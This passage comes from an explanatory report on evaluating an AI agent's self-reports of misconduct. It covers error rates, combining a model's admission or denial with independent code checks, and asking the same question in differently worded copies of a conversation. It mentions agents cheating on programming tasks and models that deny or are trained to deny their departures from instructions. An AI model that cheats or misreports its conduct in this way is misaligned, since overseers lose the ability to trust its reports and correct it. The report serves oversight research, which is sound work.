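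Overseers therefore need to measure both rates for the same model, on the same kind of question and task. To do this, they need runs where they can check what happened without relying on the model's report. Ozer and Nti's programming tasks are useful because the code shows whether the agent cheated. But the cheating in them is easy to recognise, and the hit rate may be lower for subtler misconduct. The rates can also change when the model is updated, so overseers have to measure them again each time.

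An answer is most useful when combined with independent evidence. Suppose an automated check of the code raises the probability of misconduct in a run from 5 to 30 percent. If the denial-prone model then admits misconduct, the probability rises to 90 percent. If it denies misconduct, the probability falls only to 26 percent, so the denial does not justify closing the investigation. The calculation assumes that the model's error rates are the same in flagged and unflagged runs, and that the check does not rely on the agent's own account, since that would count the same evidence twice.

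Independent evidence is also currently incomplete. In October 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that misalignment in Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace that reasoning as a source of evidence.

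Overseers should not base an important decision on the answer to a single wording of a question. An overseer who asks "Did you follow the user's instructions throughout?" should also ask, in a separate copy of the conversation, "Did you depart from the user's instructions at any point?" If the agent says yes to both, the overseer has learned very little about the run. Even consistent answers may reflect training to deny such departures.
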